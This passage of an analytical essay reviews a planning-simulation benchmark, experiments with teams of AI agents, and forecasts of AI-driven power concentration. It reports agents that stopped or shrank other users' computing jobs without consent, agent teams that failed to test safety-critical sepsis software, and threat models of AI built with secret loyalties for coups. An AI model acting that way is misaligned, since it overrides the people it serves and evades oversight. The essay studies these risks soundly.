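*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates economies and runs each one under a planner and under two kinds of market. Every economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's estimates of what people want are off by about 3% on average. The planner calculates what every sector must make from these estimates and a production matrix, which records how much of each sector's output the other sectors use up. If making a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and mining a ton of coal wears out a tenth of a ton of steel, the mills have to make 100 tons of steel for people to get 95, because mining the 50 tons of coal the mills need uses up the other 5.

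In the ordinary market, firms produce more when they expect a better margin, and prices move with shortages and surpluses over ten rounds. The second market, which he calls a meta-market, has steadier prices and a bigger automatic reserve. The program scores all three on eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of people's rights, under 25 different sets of weights.

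| Lower is better | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten main economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for combinations of problems, such as cyberattacks and corruption, that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market, and found none. The planner came closest to doing worse in an economy short of capacity, where its loss rose to 0.24 and the meta-market's to 0.32.

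He nevertheless denies that this shows planning works better, because the program favors the planner in several ways:

- Only the planner uses the production matrix. Firms don't buy inputs from one another, which spares them some shortages but also stops them from reacting to a bottleneck elsewhere. The scoring also treats everything the planner makes as available to the public, so it would count 100 tons of steel in the example, not 95.
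- The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them move. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, it should leave about 150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59 sectors empty. In a sample economy 61 sectors, or 41%, had no firm.
- The planner's rights violations are always zero. The search for weak points gave extra credit for finding such violations, but it could never find one.
- The planner has a rule that raises essential goods toward 94% of demand when capacity allows, and the scoring gives extra weight to those goods. The markets have no such rule, which explains much of the result in the fuel crisis.
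- The planner receives an average of the hidden local information in each region, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a center could not easily collect.

The empty sectors look like an especially serious flaw, since a shortage in a real market attracts new sellers. Fernández Salguero ran 100 more economies and the planner won in all of them, but more runs can't correct a bias present in every one. The benchmark's evidence on computation is more reliable. The program solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second, although a real plan would have to cover far more products.

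### Work that splits into parts

Experiments with AI agents can be fairer because every arrangement can use the same models and tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** One agent divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
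- **Decentralized.** The agents discuss the task as equals and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator directs the agents, but they can also message one another.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks and gave each arrangement the same total computing budget. The table leaves out the hybrid teams, which usually did about as well as the centralized or decentralized ones.

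| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | no change | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft, a video game | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. On the sixth set, made up of command-line jobs, centralized teams did 19% worse than a single agent.

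Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third studies its operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could craft a wall in three steps, while a centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

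Only part of the 81% gain on financial analysis came from the coordinator. Agents that never communicated gained 57%, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work. Teams of equals were only two percentage points behind centralized teams on that task, and they did better on three of the other four tasks in the table. Both kinds of team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

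A coordinator may be more useful for catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' transcripts that errors multiplied 17-fold in independent teams, 8-fold in decentralized ones and 4-fold in centralized ones. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused. The arrangements differed much less in how often they failed tasks, and the error figures were poor predictors of which arrangement would succeed.

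The most reliable finding is that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much more alone, so coordination may now help with fewer tasks of this size. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering tasks and found that neither delegating work to other agents nor running several in parallel significantly beat the basic setup.

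Matching the computing budget matters because a team makes more attempts than one agent. *PACE* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures in which a team scores 70% and a single agent scores 60%, but the team uses about seven times as much text. If the single agent used that much text to answer the question seven times and took the most common answer, it would score 72%.

### How much authority a coordinator needs

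Later experiments varied how agents share out the work. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents, using another AI model to grade the results. One comparison tested two methods. With one method, a coordinator gave 16 agents their roles and they all worked at once. With the other, the agents worked one after another in a fixed order, and each read the finished work so far before choosing what to add. The second method scored 14% higher, and the gain was about 12% with two other models.

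In an earlier trial with eight agents, those that chose their roles simultaneously often duplicated one another's work. They scored 0.50, compared with 0.64 for agents under a coordinator and 0.72 for agents acting in a fixed order. Letting agents choose their own roles helped a strong model slightly but made a weaker one do about 10% worse.

The fixed order probably did better because of information as much as freedom. Each agent could see what the others had done, while agents under the coordinator worked only from its plan. The fixed order was also a mixture of central and distributed coordination, since someone had to set it, and it is slow when sixteen agents take turns.

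Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, varied only the manager's right to reject work. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each team wrote one report with a manager who could reject work and order up to two revisions, and another with a manager who could only comment.

The reports written without this authority were slightly clearer and more useful. AI models gave them an average score of 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the others. Before any revisions, the two kinds of report were indistinguishable. The revisions added hedging words such as "may" and "could". The manager had no way to check whether strategic advice was right, so the writers seem to have responded to criticism by becoming vaguer. The two kinds of report were equally accurate about the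 laptops' specifications, but the teams with a powerful manager used 51.5% more computing.

In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), coding teams of eight did equally well with and without a coordinator. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) found that a coordinator with no fixed rules made no difference where a team didn't need one, and did harm where the team couldn't recover from its mistakes.

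Some researchers replace the coordinator with a market. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents that had learned to bid scored 41.5 on a crafting task, compared with 25.4 for the next-best method of coordination. The comparison favors bidding because the researchers trained the bidders but not the alternatives. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents sell partly finished work to one another. The market didn't need perfect competition to work, but it collapsed when any step had only one possible buyer. *MarketBench* (2026) points out that agents must also judge their own costs and chances of success to bid sensibly.

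### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in most of these teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who want different things from the same limited resource. It compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message one another.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run computing jobs overnight on a budget too small to run them all. In another, four programmers wanted their code fixes accepted before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so other patients' appointments had to be moved. The table gives the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result, and the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing theirs.

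| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did.

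Teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing budget setting, many agents did nothing. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some models from other companies instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times a night. Nights with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total.

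At the clinic, pooled information explains part of the gap between teams and coordinators. When each patient gave all the important facts in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 93% as a team and 97% as a coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, which different agents might answer, the team fell to 57% and the coordinator to 93%. But Opus 5's teams often failed to book the patient even when they had every fact.

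The remedies also varied. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent improved results at every team size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single coordinator, but larger teams did not. On the code fixes, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order of priority. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator's 84%, although a coordinator with the same instructions might also have improved. In the group bookings, a leader made no difference. Agents were placing the order before they had read their messages. With a rule that made them read first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply retried.

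### Who checks the whole product

A team with a manager can also neglect something important. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient.

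The study compared software written by a single agent with software written by a team, in which a manager split the work among eight other agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Two weaker models showed hardly any gap. The teams' less cautious software also saved money, but the researchers count the result as a failure because they take the single agent's balance between caution and cost as the standard.

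In the transcripts, each agent appeared to focus on its own part. Teams were less likely to test the complete software, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. The average gap across the models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors.

Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling agents to report concerns to the manager or having them review one another's work. Naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with the right to change any part of the software, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. A safety specification written by the manager added 15 points by itself. It did not make agents test more, so it probably made them more cautious. The two measures together added 32 points and were the most reliable.

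The results were less clear when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gaps were 3 to 17 points, and neglect explained them well for only one model. The sepsis result still helps compare central and distributed coordination, because the failing team had a central manager but no single agent with both the job of checking the whole product and the authority to change it.

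### Agents with the same owner

Most of these agents worked for one owner, so they had no reason to lie about what they could do, to hoard as the Chinese supermarket's staff did, or to leave as owners on the car-rental platform did. Experiments with agents that share a goal don't test whether participants will be honest or willing to take part, which are two of the main difficulties when separate firms coordinate.

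Paliskara and colleagues come closest to studying rival interests, but they score results as if each person's account of a job's importance were true. An agent that pushes through its own user's minor job lowers the group's score, even if that user is pleased. A coordinator serving rival firms would first have to find out whose claims were true, and a firm that lost out could refuse to cooperate.

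Agents that run on the same model are also more alike than employees are. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose whether to use a shared resource, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents used the resource about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers helped by making agents in the same group choose differently. People in a firm already differ in experience and temperament, so they may have less need for assigned numbers.

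The small size of the tasks also limits the evidence. They were short, and no agent had to spend years learning what a neighborhood likes to eat or decide whether to build a factory. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents together for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, so results from small jobs may not hold for very large ones.

These experiments are therefore good evidence about how a company should organize its own AI agents, much weaker evidence about firms run by people, and almost no evidence about whole economies. They would matter more if firms became fully automated, as some forecast, because such a firm could give all its agents one goal. Its suppliers and customers would still have their own agents, and the firm's team lead would have no authority over them.

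## Forecasts of AI-enabled power concentration

People expect AI to concentrate economic or political control in several ways, including through fully automated firms. Some forecasts assume that one body can now run a business or a country better than many people deciding separately, and trials that compare algorithms with managers help to test that assumption. Other forecasts depend on who owns the computers or commands the police. These would hold even if central planning worked badly, so the success of ordering software is not evidence for them.

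### Bigger firms and weaker managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their main reason is that once AI has given headquarters the managers' knowledge, headquarters can coordinate the managers' work better than the managers can.

The evidence supports this step for routine decisions. Alibaba's algorithms kept less stock than its human buyers and still ran out less often, and DiDi's central matching seems to have served more riders than letting drivers race for trips. The evidence is weaker where people have recent or private information. Car-parts buyers did better than the software on new parts, and many owners on the car-rental platform left when an algorithm set their prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think local decisions may keep an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation, which fits how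 decentralized factories performed in the recession.

Managers can lose power without firms getting bigger. Suppose 500 independent grocers subscribe to the same ordering software and stop overriding it. One vendor's program now sets how much milk all 500 shops order, so coordination has become central, but every grocer still owns her shop. Statistics on firm size would miss the change. A survey of whether headquarters or the store manager decides would also miss it, because the decision is now made outside the firm. The vendor might gain a lot of power over the grocers, especially once they had forgotten how to order without the software.

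Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a way AI may increase centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization. Both descriptions fit, because one person would make all of the firm's decisions, but the economy might have many more firms. Each such firm would be tiny and linked to many others through market transactions.

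### A company run by copies

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company in which AIs do every job, including management. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, uses Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing and relies on filtered reports. An AI version of him would face no such limit:

1. The company copies the AI as often as its computers allow, and the copies replace all 30,000 middle managers.
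2. Each copy specializes, for example in one product or one set of negotiations.
3. A central version, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new ones.

Patel thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central version alone, because overlooking one risk can cost tens of billions. He is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

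This forecast requires central coordination to work far better than it has in any firm so far. Patel thinks it could because the copies would all want the same thing and would lose nothing in passing on what they know. Experiments with teams of AI agents give some reason for doubt, since agents that shared a goal still sometimes duplicated one another's work, or looked after their own parts and neglected the whole. Patel could fairly reply that those agents communicated through written messages, while he imagines machines that share their internal representations directly, though nobody has run a company that way.

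Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* managers each forecast demand with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two managers' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average forecast is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 managers each make estimates that are off by about 10%, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is off by about 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 7%. If they are exact copies of one AI manager with the same information, the error stays at 10%. Zillow had this kind of problem when it bought thousands of homes based on one forecast. A company could deliberately make its copies differ, but it would lose some of the unity that Patel values.

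Patel doesn't think one company will inevitably take over the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide, and that a firm that grows too large risks letting its plans drift from that measure. This is a milder version of Rothbard's limit on the size of firms. Patel also expects power to shift inside the company, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. That shift would strengthen whoever controlled the managers, even if the firm planned no better than its rivals.

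### Cheaper dealings between strangers

AI may also cut the cost of buying and selling, the possibility Coase raised in his footnote about inventions. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf to make it cheaper to find a trading partner, communicate and make a contract. In slides presenting the work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because many transaction costs are labor costs.

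A bakery can employ its own driver or hire a courier for each delivery. If managing a driver costs $8 a delivery, arranging a courier costs $10, and everything else costs the same, the bakery employs a driver. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of managing a driver to $4 and the cost of arranging a courier to $3. The bakery switches to couriers, even though managing a driver costs half as much as before. A forecast of smaller firms is therefore compatible with better management, as long as the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of managing. Patel assumes that the cost of managing falls faster, and neither the essay nor the paper has measurements that would show which is right.

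Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as prices that are deliberately hard to compare and congestion, where an employer may receive ten thousand applications for one job if applying takes no effort. They leave open whether people would gain overall. In *Worse Together*, one coordinator usually beat separate agents, which is another reason for caution, although agents in a market would also have prices to guide them.

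How much AI agents concentrate power depends largely on whether they work within one platform or across several. A marketplace's own shopping agent could steer users toward the sellers who pay most, which might give the marketplace's owner more power even though users make millions of separate purchases. An agent that compares every marketplace would protect buyers the way using two ride-hailing apps protects drivers.

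Goldfarb's forecast, in which AI gives small firms the abilities of large ones, also depends on access. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task, and a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. These are good signs that AI's abilities will spread, but people who use a model through a company's website depend on that company, which can change the price or withdraw the service. Goldfarb recognizes that wide access would also help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or spread false information.

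### What the center can't know

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 article in The Atlantic, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described democracies and dictatorships as rival ways of processing data. The Soviet Union gathered information and decisions in one place, which worked badly with the technology of the time. Harari argued that such centralization could become an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. In his example, a government that forced a billion people to hand over their DNA and medical records could build better medical algorithms than a country that protected privacy.

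This forecast depends more than any other here on central coordination being better than distributed coordination, and the medical example supports only part of it. Pooled records help predict disease, but hospitals with different owners can pool them too. A government with a perfect medical database would still have to decide how much steel to make. Goldstein and a co-author (2026) add in the Minnesota Law Review that recent advances in reinforcement learning have made user data much less important for improving AI. Medical records may be an exception, since nothing else can replace them.

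The economist Daron Acemoglu gave two replies to this kind of argument in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. The first is Hayek's point that some knowledge can't enter into statistics. The second is that concentrated power would be dangerous even if the computation worked. Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s, but he used it to take as much grain as possible, and the resulting famine killed five million Ukrainians. Better planning would have made that policy more efficient.

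Not all AI companies expect central intelligence to win. Thinking Machines, for example, cited Hayek in July 2026 and described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting", according to a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, since a fairly simple statistical model can copy a salesperson's pricing, which an abacus can't do.

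Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in more detail. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, his speech and how he behaved last time, but she couldn't list these cues. A computer could learn from recordings, but somebody has to choose what to record, and that choice already involves judgments about what matters. The essay concludes that more computing power can't solve this problem.

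The bank manager example is weaker than it seems, because an algorithm could predict repayment as well as she does without understanding the borrower the way she does. The essay acknowledges that self-driving cars already do something people once thought a machine could never learn. An experiment could test whether a bank manager predicts better than a model, and algorithms have won many such comparisons when there were many past cases to learn from.

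The essay's better example is the Sony Walkman. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People wanted one only after it existed, so no database could have contained that demand. This is good evidence for letting different firms try different things, but not for letting local managers decide, because Morita was at the top of the company and overruled the people below him.

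One Cosmos Institute reader objects that the essay's arguments explain why nobody will plan everything but don't rule out a society far more centralized than today's. The reader compares an ant colony with a human body, which is also not centrally planned, since individual cells do most of its work, but is much more centralized.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that AI could mislead the rulers who rely on it. Dictators already struggle to learn what is happening because people are afraid to tell them, and an algorithm trained on the resulting data can repeat its errors while appearing objective.

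The error can last. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each police patrol detects 1% of the crimes in its district. A ruler who distrusts district A sends 60 patrols there and 40 to district B, so the police record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime then recommends the same split each month, which seems to confirm the ruler's suspicion. Target Canada's headquarters was misled in a similar way by stock figures that its own rewards had distorted.

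If Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, Harari is wrong to expect dictatorships to plan better. But a misled ruler may stay in power for a long time, so their argument is more a reason to expect bad government than to expect power to become less concentrated.

### Governing without people's help

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have a reason to look after people, even where nobody votes, because economies and governments need them. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even totalitarian ones need people to staff the police. If AI does the work more cheaply, the paper argues, that reason disappears, and firms and governments that keep people in these jobs lose out to those that don't.

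AI could take away the leverage people have when they can withdraw their labor or property. The strike by Chile's truck drivers threatened the whole economy, but a government with a fleet of driverless trucks could have ignored it. The owners on the car-rental platform had similar leverage because they could leave, but a company with its own driverless cars would not have to persuade anybody to stay.

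Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, they can't afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In either case, power may pass to institutions that AI runs and no person really controls, rather than to a small group of people.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a country that depends on AI revenue with one that depends on oil revenue. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and expects to collect $150,000 more in taxes over her working life. If AI reduces that gain to $40,000, the education no longer pays for itself. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers could still afford to educate her, but it would have less reason to do so.

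Such incentives are real but don't settle the outcome. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay their pensions, partly because they vote. *The Intelligence Curse* also quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their power. On this view, AI in the police and army is more worrying than AI in the economy, because it could remove that threat.

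Coups have always needed many people to obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. A developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at tasks such as cyberattacks and military strategy.

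None of these forecasts depends on central planning outperforming local decisions. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* would apply equally to an economy of a million competing firms, provided that AI did the jobs. A coup needs more force than its opponents can muster, and its leaders can then stay in power for decades while running the economy badly. In 1973 the Chilean army overthrew a government that had an unusually ambitious system for managing industry, and it did not have to plan production better to do so.

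Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar forecasts describe people sliding toward disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests or new laws. He thinks the biggest disruption may come from people reacting to what they expect AI to do, before it can do it.

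Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives too little attention to open conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider remedies and explain why they might backfire. For example, if the state shares out the profits of AI, citizens come to depend on a state that needs them less than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the reasonable standard that a forecast of permanent disempowerment must explain why the available corrections fail. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they fail because people who have lost control of the army can't easily regain it by voting. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's larger firms would still face courts, rivals and elections, so their forecast alone does not meet the standard.

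### Owning what everyone needs

A company or country can also gain power by owning something that others can't do without. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the risk of power centralization mainly in these terms, as power and resources gathering among groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful AI. The definition doesn't mention better planning.

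How likely AI is to concentrate power depends partly on which stage of AI production one considers. Goldstein and his co-author argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everybody most cheaply. Training the best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The comparison leaves out stronger models that companies keep for their own use, which matter most for a coup.

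*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration at every stage of the AI supply chain on a single index and finds that it rises from the finished models back to the inputs needed to make them. Many companies may therefore offer good models while relying on the same few suppliers. Goldfarb's condition that several competing models remain available would then be met, but a supplier or its government could still decide which companies get to compete.

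Such an owner wouldn't need to plan anybody else's business, because distributed coordination can leave a great deal of power at the center. Suppose one company made nearly all the world's AI chips and auctioned them every morning. The buyers would decide how to use the chips, and prices would coordinate their decisions, but the company would still choose how many chips to sell and whom to exclude. Feeding America's head office has similar power over its auction because it sets the food banks' budgets.

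### From economic to political power

Dominating an industry does not automatically give a company political power, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways economic power can lead to it. They say the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether those with power are accountable.

Lobbying is the most familiar way for firms to turn market power into political power. Suppose a change in the law is worth $1 billion a year to an industry. If one firm makes up the whole industry, it gains the full amount and may spend hundreds of millions to get the change. If 100 equal firms share the industry, each gains $10 million and would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. A more concentrated industry may therefore lobby harder even when its total profits are the same. *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power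 gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can use to protect its market.

A firm can pay for lobbyists with profits from a patent or from buying up rivals just as well as with profits from good logistics, so its planning ability has no part in this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens. This supports the idea that money matters in politics, but the research came out in 2014 and can't show how much AI will add to that influence.

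Companies that provide information have another source of influence. People increasingly rely on AI to search, summarize and choose what they read, and Acemoglu worries that much of humanity may get its information from the same model. The owner of that model could influence elections without controlling what shops order. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also suggest a slower effect. If AI reduces the reward for learning, fewer people may acquire the skills that help them take part in politics, but they call this an open question.

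Private power can also become state power. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines the three largest AI companies gathering a huge amount of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. The companies' central databases matter a great deal in this scenario, even if nobody uses them to run an economy.

The two kinds of power are less closely linked than these arguments may suggest. Chile's truckers had great political influence although no single company employed them all. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, but remains a strong democracy. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

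### Signs to look for

Some popular statistics fit almost every forecast. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the ten largest American companies account for about 38% of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. One of the surveyed experts treats the top ten's share of a leading stock index as proof that centralization is already here. But a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and those profits could come from better planning, scarce chips or a lack of competitors. More specific observations would help to tell the forecasts apart:

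| Forecast | Does it need central coordination to work better? | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger firms, weaker managers | Yes | Firms that use AI to take decisions away from managers outperform those that use it to advise them | Independent shops with the same software keep up with the chains |
| Firms run by copies of one leader | Yes, inside the firm | Automated firms stop buying services and do the work themselves at lower cost | Automated firms keep splitting up or buying from specialists |
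| Dictatorships gain from pooling data | Yes, across a country | Countries that pool everyone's data pull ahead in many industries | They pull ahead only in a few fields, such as genetics |
| Cheaper markets, smaller firms | No, it needs dealings between firms to become cheaper faster than management | Firms buy more from outsiders, and agents compare many platforms | Most agents work only on their owner's platform |
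| AI's abilities spread widely | No, it needs many people to have good AI | Small firms gain market share, and freely available models stay close to the best | Companies keep their best models to themselves for years |
| Rulers misled by their own systems | No, it needs central systems to fail without the ruler noticing | Official figures move away from independent ones as governments adopt AI | AI helps rulers notice and correct false reports |
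| Institutions stop needing people | No, it needs AI to replace human labor | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, and spending on schools falls | Wages shrink as a share of the economy, but public spending on people holds up |
| AI-enabled coups | No, it needs force that doesn't depend on people's consent | Armies and police adopt AI that answers to one leader | Several independent bodies have to approve and inspect such systems |

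Some of these signs would appear late. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% from oil. But a government could lose its reason to invest in people well before its accounts looked like Saudi Arabia's, and a rise in corporate tax rates would increase the corporate share without any change in AI. Hidden loyalties in military software might give no public sign before someone used them.

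Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions and whether industries that use more of it become more concentrated. Both tests would be useful, but neither would show that central decisions work better, because firms can centralize to follow fashion. A retailer could test that directly by giving every store the same AI system and data, then letting the system decide in a randomly chosen half of the stores and managers decide with its advice in the rest. The trial should last several years to capture what managers learn when they expect to keep their authority and what they forget after losing it.
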